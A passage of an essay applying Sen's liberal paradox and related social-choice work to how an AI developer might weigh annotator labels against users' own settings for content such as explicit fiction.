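Karni proves that people can manipulate this rule by misreporting their preferences. If Angelina would really rather stay single than marry the judge, Edwin keeps his right and they both stay single. She can get the marriage to Edwin that she wants by pretending to prefer the judge to staying single. Edwin can respond by pretending that he would rather see her marry the judge than marry her himself. This restores his right, and Angelina will end up with the judge unless she drops her own pretence. Karni says that whether such a result is just depends on one's view of choices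 based on threats, counter-threats and cheating. Lena could do the same by asking for a story that she doesn't want to read, so that the model shows it to Paul.

Karni also shows that removing an outcome the rule didn't choose can change the result. If a filter prevents the model from ever showing Lena the story, Paul has no reason to give up his right, and nobody sees the story. Karni treats this change as a failure of collective rationality, but it seems sensible here. Paul's right lapsed only because Lena would otherwise have read the story, which the filter prevents.

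A developer that used Gibbard's rule would have to infer Paul's consent from his ranking of what he and Lena might see, and ordinary labels don't contain that ranking. An opt-in setting is simpler and leaves the decision to Paul. He could still offer Lena a bargain in which he reads the story and she doesn't. But to enforce it, someone would have to monitor what each of them reads, and that would intrude on their private choices.

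### Preferences that people don't want to count

In *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976), Sen proposed keeping individual rights and limiting the Pareto condition. A person can have a preference without wanting it to influence a collective decision. Paul might hate the thought of Lena reading the story but accept that it is her business. He would still rather see it himself than have her see it, but he could ask that this preference not count. The Pareto condition would then no longer rank "Paul" above "Lena", so Lena would get the story. Only one of them needs to do this, because everybody's preferences must agree and count for the condition to apply.

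Sen (1996), in *Rights*, wrote that thinking about the paradox can affect how we interpret "preference" and "unanimity". He added that it raises questions about how people form preferences in a society where their lives affect one another.

Some writers would give up rights instead. According to Chang (2000), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argue for welfarism, the view that only people's welfare matters in moral judgements about policy, on the grounds that other moral principles conflict with the Pareto principle. In the story example, giving up both protected choices would leave only the Pareto condition, which rules out showing the story to Lena but doesn't settle whether Paul or nobody should see it.

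A developer could apply Sen's idea by asking annotators to set aside their own distaste when a response affects only the person who requested it. The developer could also filter out labels that seem to express such distaste. Under Sen's proposal, Paul withdraws his preference out of respect for Lena's rights, whereas a developer who filters labels discards it without asking him. Conitzer and colleagues worry that developers might remove whatever feedback they find inconvenient, and this worry applies to filtering.

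The developer also can't remove every nosy preference. Hired annotators judge responses for other people, so this could mean discarding nearly all of their labels. It would remove objections to bomb-making instructions as well as objections to explicit fiction. A label favouring refusal looks the same in both cases, so the developer has to filter by subject and decide which subjects should be left to the user. Arrow faced a similar difficulty with the landowner who disliked both factory smoke and heathenism, because he couldn't tell from people's rankings alone which objections deserved to count.

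In *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, Saari and Petron (2006) propose, as one of their solutions to Sen's problem, that a person gets to decide only if the choice doesn't impose "strong negative externalities" on others. They read Sen's cycles as showing where people's choices cause difficulties for others. The story example seems to fit this reading. When Lena exercises her right, she replaces Paul's favorite outcome with his least favorite, and Paul does the same to her when he exercises his.

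This is a good reason to limit the user's choice when the output is bomb-making instructions, but it is much less convincing when the output is fiction that Lena reads in private. The only effect on Paul is that he dislikes her reading it, and someone who believes in personal freedom would deny that his dislike gives him a claim against her. Developers who adopt the criterion still have to decide which effects on other people count as harm.

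### Rights as limits on the vote

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that rights shouldn't be part of a social ranking. In a passage that Mezzetti quotes, Nozick argues that people exercise their rights first, which "fixes some features of the world". Society can then use a voting rule to choose among the remaining possibilities.

For a language model, this means letting users control certain settings and using annotators' labels only for what the settings leave open. Lena can turn explicit fiction on, and Paul can turn it off. Annotators can still influence how well the model writes an explicit story, but their labels don't determine who sees one, so the developer doesn't have to identify and discount nosy preferences about who should.

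Paul and Lena can still both dislike the result. With separate settings, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Lena's setting is off | Lena's setting is on |
|---|---|---|
| Paul's setting is off | Nobody sees the story | Only Lena sees it |
| Paul's setting is on | Only Paul sees it | Both see it |

From best to worst, Paul ranks these "nobody", "only Paul", "only Lena", "both". Lena ranks them "both", "only Paul", "only Lena", "nobody". Paul prefers to turn his setting off and Lena prefers to turn hers on, whatever the other does. So only Lena sees the story, although both would prefer that only Paul saw it.

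Many later writers followed Nozick in describing rights as the freedom to choose from a set of permitted actions, as in a game. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008), in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights*, stress that these writers don't claim to resolve Sen's impossibility, and they cite proofs that versions of it still hold. Someone who agrees with Nozick can accept this, because they think what Lena reads was never a matter for collective decision. The drawback is that the Pareto condition then applies only to the outcomes that remain after people have used their rights.

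Somebody also has to decide which rights people have. Suzumura and Yoshihara describe a smoker and a non-smoker who share a train compartment. If the railway company lets passengers smoke freely, the smoker smokes and the non-smoker leaves. If it requires the non-smoker's permission, the non-smoker refuses and nobody smokes. Each rule favours a different passenger by giving that passenger a right. Sen argued similarly in 1992 that describing rights as games leaves open how society decides which actions to permit.

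The same question arises if Paul and Lena share a conversation with a model. The developer could let either of them request an explicit story, leaving the other to log out, or it could require both to agree. We can't use their rights to decide which rule is better, because they don't have those rights until the developer chooses a rule.

Suzumura and Yoshihara treat this as a decision society makes before people reveal their preferences about particular outcomes. Individuals judge each system of rights together with the outcome it would produce, so they can value a procedure for its own sake. A rule then combines these judgements, and it must satisfy conditions modelled on Arrow's. Suzumura and Yoshihara identify circumstances in which such a rule exists and selects a system that is both liberal and efficient.

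A developer could ask a representative group of annotators to help choose users' rights in this way. It would have to ask them who should decide whether Lena sees an explicit story, because they can't answer that question by comparing two responses to her request.
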